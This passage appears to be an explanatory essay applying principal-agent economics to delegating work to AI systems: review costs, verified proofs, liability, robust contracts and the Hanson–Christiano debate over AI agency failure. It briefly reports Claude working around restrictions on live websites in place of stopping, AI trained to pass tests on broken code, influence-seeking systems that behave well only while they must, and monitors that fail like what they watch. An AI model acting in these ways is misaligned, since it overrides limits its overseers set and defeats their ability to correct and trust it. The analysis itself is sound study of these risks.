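AI review saves some of that time, but people then have to check the AI's comments. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 89% of developers said they check whether AI comments on the changes they review are valid.

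Human review is also patchy in open-source projects. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes people made with AI were closed without explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related projects at 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for it.

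### More code, but few more releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) looked further along the production process. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub to compare those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

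| Output | Multiple of its previous level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Saved sets of changes (commits) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

New apps also became more common in most of the four app marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any marketplace.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by human work that AI output can't easily replace. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for the human work that follows. For a rough illustration, let A be the amount of code and H the amount of later human work, with both starting at 1 and counting equally:

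output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code while human work stays the same raises output by 21%. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

Not all of this shortfall should be counted as a monitoring cost. The human work includes managing releases as well as reviewing code, and even a perfectly trustworthy AI system could leave some of that work to people. The study also excludes most software that companies write for their own use, and it measures quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads.

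### Work that a machine can check

Review takes much less work when a simple program can do it reliably. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that mathematical proofs about software suit AI systems because it doesn't matter if the system writes nonsense, since a small proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the system tries again. In terms of the landlord's tests, careless work can almost never pass, so the principal doesn't have to trust whoever did it.

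When a computer can check the work, its length matters little. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's Claude model. The proof ran to about 17 million lines of code, too many for anyone to read. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the organisation behind the proof language Lean confirmed it by computer the next day.

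Anthropic and the verification firm Theorem applied the same idea to ordinary software in October 2026. According to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, Claude proved that 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries would not cause crashes under stated conditions, and a separate program checked the proofs. The work also exposed bugs that ordinary testing had missed for years. But each guarantee is limited to the properties, inputs and assumptions in its proof, and the proofs apply to single-threaded programs for one type of processor.

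Before a machine can check software, someone also has to state what the software should do. Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that designers can't foresee everything that will go wrong once people start using an application. Software can therefore be proved to meet a specification that is itself wrong, much as a worker can earn a bonus by meeting the wrong performance measure.

An Anthropic experiment suggests how much a clear specification helps an AI find bugs. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test on 21 known bugs, each of which broke a rule the software should have followed. Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of them by reviewing the code alone, and 20 when the researchers also told it the rule. A newer model, Mythos 5.2, found 15 without the rule. It may have remembered some of them from its training, since it found only five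 of the nine bugs that no model could recall.

Checking can also move the bottleneck to fixing the problems it finds. In one month, an Anthropic project found more than 10,000 possible serious flaws in open-source software. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* reports that 1,726 had been confirmed, 1,094 of them serious, but developers had fixed only 97.

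### Work that is hard to judge

A proof checker cannot determine which research project is worth pursuing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI models to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. The researchers had discussed their disagreements before giving final scores, and the test used only judgements they were highly confident in. Even so, Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with the test's answers only 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time.

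With 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%, so Fable's result is barely distinguishable from guessing. One reader of the *TASTE* summary objected that the judges had too few resources to form a considered opinion. Better-informed judges might agree more often, but informing them would make each judgement more expensive.

AI systems do much better at safety research when a test can measure the result. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI systems develop training methods to reduce ten known failures, such as deception and flattery, that public benchmarks already measured. The best methods reduced these failures significantly. A principal can therefore delegate the search for a solution more safely than the choice of problem.

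### Guarantees and liability

When the buyer can't judge the work, a guarantee may help. A provider can offer a warranty, which promises a remedy for faulty work, or an indemnity, which covers claims by people the work harms. Either can serve as a bond, because the provider loses money if the AI system fails. A provider can also prove which model it used, but this takes a lot of computing. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports a computing overhead of about 72 times for one such method.

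Kolt (2026) explains in *Governing AI Agents* that fines and prison deter only those who value money or freedom, so penalties have to fall on a company or a person. Developers could perhaps build AI systems that value their own money, but that would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Kolt also doubts that people can adequately monitor systems that work faster than they do and on a larger scale. AI monitors might keep up, but they can fail in the same ways as the systems they monitor. On the other hand, AI systems can keep detailed records automatically, and researchers can run experiments on them that they could never run on an employee.

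Whether a guarantee helps depends on who can prevent the harm. In the earlier example, the company's AI system errs one time in ten. Suppose the provider might be able to halve that rate by spending 4 more per program, and the price of 2 covers its other costs. The table shows the total surplus of buyer and provider.

| | Provider can't reduce errors | Provider can halve errors for 4 |
|---|---|---|
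| Buyer bears the harm | 61 | 61 |
| Provider bears the harm | 48 | 69 |

If the buyer bears the harm, she reviews the work, and the provider has no reason to spend the extra 4. If the provider bears it, the buyer stops reviewing. That wastes 13 when only review can catch errors, but the two together gain 8 when the provider can prevent errors. The warranty could require the buyer to review the work, but she might then approve everything without reading it. Insuring the buyer would also weaken her reason to review.

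Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, discuss a similar principle from the economics of law, which places liability on whoever can avoid the accident most cheaply. That is often the provider, since users may be unable to recognise or correct a defect. But providers can't foresee every use of their systems and may refuse to accept a risk they can't measure. Insurers would struggle to set a premium for the same reason. Gabison and Xian therefore want providers and users to divide the risk by contract, once legislators and courts have clarified who is liable without one.

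Under American law, liability for harm caused by an AI system depends largely on whether a court treats the system as a product or a service. The maker of a defective product is usually liable even if it was careful, whereas a service provider is usually liable only if it failed to take reasonable care. The user can also be liable for choosing an unsuitable system or failing to supervise it. When several AI systems cause harm together and nobody can separate their contributions, a court may hold each responsible party liable for the full amount.

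Kolt warns against applying agency law too literally. A principal's liability for an agent's wrongs can depend on how much control she has, so a company might reduce its liability by supervising its AI systems less. Kolt would instead consider who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. A stricter standard for specialised systems could also discourage the richest developers from building them, leaving the work to companies with less money to spend on safety.

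### Errors that get through

In October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes cases where Claude acted on real websites in ways nobody intended. In most of them, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Such a precaution has a cost, because it also rules out useful work. Jensen and Meckling made the same point about contractual limits on managers.

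The harm from faulty work that passes review is harder to estimate. He and colleagues couldn't estimate it for their company because they had no data on service failures. A fair estimate would also subtract the harm from errors that people make and miss. Anthropic's bug test turned up 316 further bugs in older versions of established software, and 127 of them were neither fixed nor known to the maintainers.

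Only part of any such loss is an agency cost. The landlord's careful tenant still has a poor harvest one year in five, which the theory treats as bad luck. An AI system working in the user's interest can also fail because the task is too hard. Kolt argues that the problem with AI agents is often competence, whereas incentives are designed to correct motivation.

Suppose half the errors of the company's AI system come from inability and the other half from training that taught it to pass tests even when the program doesn't work. A system with the same abilities but the company's aims would err 5% of the time. Reviewing that system's work would cost 15 and prevent expected harm of 14, so the company would skip the review.

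| AI system | Company keeps |
|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 98 |
| Has the company's aims but limited ability | 73 |
| Has conflicting aims and limited ability | 61 |

Inability costs the company 25, and conflicting aims cost it another 12. That 12 is the agency cost, if the cost and accuracy of review stay the same. It is about a third of the total loss, although conflicting aims cause half the errors. To divide the loss this way, the company would need to know why its system fails, which it can't learn from a count of reversed changes or missed bugs.

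An error due to an AI system's inability can still reflect an agency problem with the provider. If the provider could have halved the error rate by spending 4 but didn't because the buyer bears the harm, the provider and the buyer together lose 8 of surplus.

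## When the agent can do things the principal has not foreseen

The company that reviews AI-written programs knows what can go wrong, how often, and how much harm it does. The landlord knows that her tenant can either take care or not. A dispute began in 2019 over whether models that assume such knowledge can guide a principal whose agent might do something she has never thought of.

### Hanson's argument and Christiano's reply

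Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described two ways people could gradually lose control of the future. In one, AI systems keep getting better at pursuing whatever is easy to measure, at the expense of what people really want. In the other, training produces systems that seek influence and behave well only as long as they have to.

Robin Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, replied that this did not fit the large literature on agency problems. Hanson expects agency costs to grow roughly in line with the work delegated. If people get twice as much done with AI, they lose about twice as much to agency problems and still come out ahead. Disaster would require the losses to grow much faster than the gains. Economists have found many things that make delegation harder, such as noisy results and agents who can coordinate, but greater intelligence is not one of them. Their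 models usually assume that agents reason perfectly, and agency costs in those models are still modest. Hanson imagines a rich twelve-year-old choosing people to manage a fortune, and suspects the child would do better with more capable managers.

The landlord's case fits this view, since doubling the value of every harvest would leave her tenant's rent unchanged.

Christiano answered that the scenario needs only ordinary rents, because AI systems could save them. Suppose AI systems start with 1% as much wealth as people, and their wealth grows by 10% a year while people's grows by 3% (invented figures). After 70 years, both groups have the same wealth. People are eight times as rich as before, but they control only half of all wealth, and their share is still falling. People might also lose a conflict with the AI systems. Agency costs leave out these effects because they measure only the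 principal's loss on the delegated task, not what the agent later does with its rent.

Hanson considered this the old worry about relative wealth, whereas Christiano's original scenario had described agency failures, such as machines that manipulate people while appearing to help them. Hanson also argued that only certain kinds of private information create agency costs, mainly information about ability and effort, and he saw no reason for cleverer agents to have much more of it. He said anyone who disagreed should produce a model that showed otherwise. Christiano replied that in the standard models the principal is as clever as the agent, and that a gap in intelligence would probably act like a gap in information. Competition could also make it hard to refuse clever agents. For example, a child ruler whose neighbours have brilliant advisers may have to hand over more and more decisions to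 advisers of his own.

### What most models assume

In 2020 Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson searched the principal-agent literature, consulted several economists, and concluded that the literature provides little evidence for or against an AI disaster, mainly because nearly all the models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. They cite an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a machine assigned to make the oceans less acidic finds a chemical reaction that also uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the air. A model in which the principal already knows about that reaction can't show how likely such a surprise is. The economist Daniel Garrett told them that it would be easy to write a model with an unforeseen harmful action, and that economists may have neglected the subject because the conclusion follows so directly.

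Carlier and Davidson also found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. They added that results in this field are sensitive to the models' assumptions, so a modest agency cost in one model may not hold in a different situation.

Hanson replied that real principals are often unaware of things their agents could do, and that if models without this feature explained real agency problems badly, economists would have had every reason to add it. Hanson also denied having called the literature strong evidence against high rents. Hanson had claimed instead that people who expect AI to be radically different from other agents bear the burden of argument. Carlier and Davidson accepted that the disaster scenario's break with past experience counts against it, but thought a sudden, very large gap in intelligence could explain the break.

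Kolt still treats principal-agent theory, together with agency law, as a robust framework for AI agents, but uses the theory to identify problems, which doesn't require predicting their size.

Most models also assume that someone will enforce the contract. Stuart Armstrong's *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* (2019) answers Hanson's example with real child rulers. Edward V of England lost his throne, and probably his life, to his protector, who became Richard III. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya, lasted 36 days before his chief administrator deposed him. Armstrong argues that agents betray their principals when they can get away with it, and that economists mostly study places where institutions prevent this.

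One reader objected that Armstrong had selected cases that ended in disaster. Advisers depose adult rulers too, so the useful comparison is whether they depose child rulers more often. Another reader pointed out that Hanson was discussing the average agent, whereas Christiano was concerned with whether any powerful AI system would become dangerous. If each act of delegation has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of betrayal, the chance of at least one betrayal in 1,000 acts is 63%.

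Carlier and Davidson gave enforcement less weight than Armstrong did, because they expected people to stop using AI systems that they couldn't hold to a contract. Stopping would protect people only if they noticed a breach in time and could manage without the system.

### Why imperfect monitoring sometimes creates a rent

Carlier and Davidson originally wrote that imperfect monitoring "will" give agents some rents. A reader asked why, since agents competing for work should bid their pay down until no rent is left, and Carlier and Davidson then changed "will" to "could".

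However poorly the landlord can observe her tenant's work, he earns an economic rent only if he can't pay a fine, because she must then rely on a bonus of 25.

Competition doesn't remove this rent. Suppose a rival with no savings offers to work for a bonus of 20. Care would raise his expected pay by only 8 and cost him 10, so he would neglect the field, and the landlord should turn him down. He could outbid the tenant only with money he already had, for example by paying for the job. Competition is better at reducing rents that come from hidden knowledge, as when each additional farmer halved the miller's agency cost.

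### A guarantee against unknown actions

*Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) drops the assumption that the principal knows all the agent's options. She knows at least one thing he can do, but he may have any number of options she doesn't know about. She judges each contract by the lowest average payoff it could give her. Both parties are indifferent to risk, the agent can't pay fines, and output can't fall below zero.

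Suppose a tenant and his landlord both know a farming method that yields 100 on average and costs him 25 in effort. If he keeps half the crop, this method leaves him 50 − 25 = 25, so he will switch to another only if it leaves him at least as much. His half must then be worth at least 25 on average, even if the other method costs him nothing. The landlord's half is worth the same, so she gets at least 25 on average, whatever other methods he can use.

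If the known method yields y at a cost of c, a share α for the agent guarantees the principal

(1 − α)(y − c/α)

This is largest when α = √(c/y), and it then equals

(√y − √c)²

A half share is therefore the best one when y = 100 and c = 25. The guarantee shrinks quickly as the known method becomes more costly for the agent:

| Agent's cost of producing 100 | Surplus | Best share for the agent | Principal's guarantee |
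|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 10% | 81 |
| 4 | 96 | 20% | 64 |
| 25 | 75 | 50% | 25 |
| 64 | 36 | 80% | 4 |

In the worst case, the tenant has an unknown method that costs him nothing and yields just over 50. He prefers it because his half of that crop is slightly more than the 25 he would make from the known method. The landlord then gets about 25, although the known method could have produced a surplus of 75. About 25 of the difference goes to the tenant as rent, and the other 25 is surplus lost by not using the known method.

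Carroll proves that no contract without a random element guarantees the principal more than the best linear one. She can be certain only of the agent's minimum earnings, and paying the agent a fixed share of output turns that minimum into one for her own income. A bonus for exceptional results gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose the known method yields 50 or 150 with equal chance, and the landlord pays only for 150. The tenant might also have a costless gamble that sometimes yields 150 and otherwise yields nothing. Even the best bonus of this kind guarantees the landlord only about 13.

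These guarantees are the same even if the agent has at most one action that the principal doesn't know about. Letting him choose from a menu of contracts doesn't improve her guarantee, but choosing the contract at random can. An unknown action that is just attractive enough for him to choose under one share may not be under another, so no single action is the worst for her under both. *Optimal Robust Contract Design* (Peng and Tang, 2024) shows that randomizing can multiply the guarantee by an arbitrarily large factor, even if she knows of only one useful action.

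### Harm that the guarantee does not cover

The landlord's guarantee depends heavily on the assumption that output can't fall below zero. If the worst possible harvest is a loss, then under Carroll's formula she pays a share of the amount by which the result exceeds that loss. With a known method that yields 100 at a cost of 25, a possible loss of 20 reduces her guarantee from 25 to about 15. If she could lose more than about 56, no fixed contract guarantees her a profit, and a landlord who looked only at the worst case would leave the field idle.

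A loss can affect the tenant's pay only if it is measured. Suppose a method the landlord has not foreseen raises the harvest to 110 at no cost to the tenant, but poisons a river and does 1,000 of damage to her other property. With a half share, the tenant would make 55 instead of 25, so he would choose it. The landlord would receive 55 and lose 1,000. A smaller share would give him the same reason to poison the river.

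An unknown action may also give the agent something other than pay. If that benefit could be worth up to B to the agent, the guarantee is the same as if the known method cost the agent 25 + B. The guarantee falls from 25 to 16 when B = 11, and to zero when B = 75. Carroll therefore says the model doesn't suit cases where the agent might be able to steal the whole output. The model also requires an agent that wants its share, and promising bonuses to language models has not established that they do.

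Carroll's result therefore answers part of Carlier and Davidson's objection. A principal can delegate safely without knowing all the agent's options if there is a limit to how badly things can go, the measure captures all the harm, and the agent has little to gain except pay. Forecasts of AI disaster usually assume that at least one of these conditions fails, so his result doesn't count against them.

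### What a simple contract gives up

A principal who does know all the agent's options can lose a lot by insisting on a linear contract. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, 2018) gives an example in which an agent produces 1 if he does nothing and 3 if he works, at a cost to him of 4/3. The principal could pay him 4/3 if output is 3 and nothing if it is 1, and keep 5/3. If she can offer only a share of output, she has to give him two-thirds to make work worthwhile, because he would also receive his share of the 1 if he did nothing. She then keeps 1, the same as if she paid him nothing.

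The gap can reach the limit mentioned earlier, a factor of n for an agent with n possible actions. But it grows only with the logarithm of the range of average outputs, and the same is true for the range of costs. A very large loss therefore requires many actions and enormous variation in both average outputs and costs. Few of the usual applications of the model meet all three conditions. Having only a few possible results doesn't limit the gap, which can be arbitrarily large even with three.

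Linear contracts look better when the principal knows less. Dütting and colleagues describe a version of the problem in which she knows the cost and average output of every action, but not how likely each result is, and a linear contract again gives the best worst-case guarantee. *Approximate Optimality of Linear Contracts Under Uncertainty* (2022) supports linear contracts without relying on the worst case, finding that they come close to the best possible contract when the principal is sufficiently uncertain about the agent.

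### When only the agent knows what is possible

Carroll's principal at least knows that there may be actions she hasn't thought of. Francetich and Schipper (2025), in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, study a buyer who has never considered some of the costs her supplier might have. Suppose the miller is such a buyer and believes that a tonne of grain costs a farmer either 2 or 4. Before she offers her menu, the farmer can tell her about a third possible cost. If he does, she considers all three equally likely.

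| Farmer's cost per tonne | Rent if she has thought only of 2 and 4 | Rent if she also learns of 1 | Rent if she also learns of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 11 | |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 11 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | No trade | | 0 |

No farmer gains by telling her that costs can be as low as 1. Farmers whose cost is 1 would be paid less, and she would also order less from the others to hold down rents. Farmers do tell her that costs can be as high as 5, because those she already knows about then look cheap by comparison, and a farmer whose cost is 5 can't trade at all without a new contract. With more than three possible costs, some farmers may prefer to keep quiet about higher ones. So the news she gets leads her to pay more.

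She also cannot learn anything from the farmers' silence, since she has no reason to expect news about a possibility she has never considered. If costs of 1, 2 and 4 are equally likely, her ignorance of the lowest cost reduces her average payoff from 22.3 to 21.3. She probably would not notice, because a farmer whose cost is 1 takes the contract she designed for a cost of 2.

In most earlier models of this kind, the principal knew more than the agent. Francetich and Schipper cite two exceptions, both about delegation. Lei and Zhao (2021) find that principals who are unaware of more contingencies delegate a larger set of projects. In Auster and Pavoni (2024), the agent reveals only extreme actions to the principal.

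A principal can sometimes pay for what she hasn't thought of. Piermont (2023), in *Iterated Revelation*, gives the example of an investor who doesn't know that the exchange rate matters. The rate is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable, and only the broker can explain how to make the choice of asset depend on it.

| Asset | Investor's payoff if the rate is favourable | If it is unfavourable | Broker's payoff |
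|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Without advice, the investor chooses B, which is worth 3 on average to the investor and 2 to the broker. With full information, the investor would choose A when the exchange rate is favourable and B when it isn't. That would be worth 5 to the investor but only 1 to the broker, so the broker says nothing. If the investor first commits to B unless the broker agrees to a replacement, the best replacement that the broker will accept is C when the rate is favourable and B otherwise. This is worth 4 to the investor and 3 to the broker. The investor therefore gets 1 more than without advice, but 1 less than with full information.

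If the investor hadn't known about B either, the broker would mention B first and the exchange rate later, because each agreed contract protects the broker in the next round. Piermont proves that any arrangement that gets the expert to reveal everything is equivalent to a series of proposals that the expert can veto. Such an arrangement fails if the principal can't commit to respecting the veto.

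A principal who can judge a proposal doesn't need to know what else the agent could have proposed. *Delegating to Multiple Agents* (2023) describes a 2018 result by Kleinberg and Kleinberg, in which an agent examines a fixed number of candidates and proposes some of them. A simple rule guarantees the principal at least half of what she would get on average by examining all the candidates herself.

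The principal can set a minimum value and accept any proposal that meets it. Suppose a steward inspects two fields for his landlord, each equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100. The better one is worth 67 on average. If the landlord accepts any field worth at least 33, she gets 54 on average even if the steward always proposes the worse of two acceptable fields. But this works only if she can recognise what a field is worth, including any harm that comes with it.

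### When the two have different models of the world

*Contracting with an Agent Under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent who is wrong about how his actions affect results. The principal knows the truth and infers his beliefs from his responses to her offers. In 20 small simulated problems where she already knew his beliefs, she promised him higher payments than she would have promised an agent with correct beliefs, but paid less because the results he expected occurred less often than he thought they would. She did better on average, and he did worse than he had expected.

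In disaster scenarios, the principal is usually the one who is wrong. The landlord's case shows how much it matters which party is wrong. Care actually raises the chance of a good harvest from 40% to 80%, but suppose one party believes it raises the chance to 90%. The tenant has no savings, and whoever holds the mistaken belief thinks a bonus of 20 is enough to induce care.

| Who believes 90% | Bonus | Does the tenant take care? | Landlord keeps |
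|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25 | Yes | 68 |
| Tenant only | 20 | Yes | 72 |
| Landlord only | 20 | No | 56 |

The landlord knows what the tenant believes in the table's second row but not in the third, where she ends up with less than the 64 she would get by offering no bonus. Her mistake costs her 12 compared with the second best. This loss comes from delegating to someone who understands the job better than she does, but it is not part of the agency cost, which is calculated as if she chooses the best contract available.

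### Whether to delegate at all

The same difference helps explain why standard models don't produce disasters. A principal who understands her situation can always refuse to delegate, so she never does worse than she would alone. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (2024) makes the same point about agents with better information. A principal who has already delegated can lose when the agent learns more, because he may discover when he would benefit from an option that harms her. But if she decides correctly whether to delegate, his extra information never makes her worse off. This supports Hanson's view of clever agents as long as the principal knows what she is delegating.

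A principal who doesn't know how likely different situations are can still limit the agent's choices. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) looks for the rule that minimises her largest possible regret, which is the gap between what she gets in a situation and the best she could have got in it. The best rule gives the agent a low default and a range of much higher options, set partly at random, but nothing in between. For example, a manager who likes to expand could keep investment low or propose a large project, but could not add a little to the budget every year. The principal still has to know which options she is permitting.

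A more capable agent may also take the principal into situations she would never have faced alone. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) accounts for this in the decision to delegate to an AI system. Suppose a company working alone handles only small projects and earns 10 on each. With an AI system it can take on projects worth 100, and the system acts in the company's interest on 60% of them. If the other projects earn nothing, the company makes 60 on average and should delegate, even though the system's aims are far from its own. But if each of the other projects loses 200, the company loses 20 on average and should not delegate. Its decision then depends on a loss it has never experienced, because its small projects could not have caused one.
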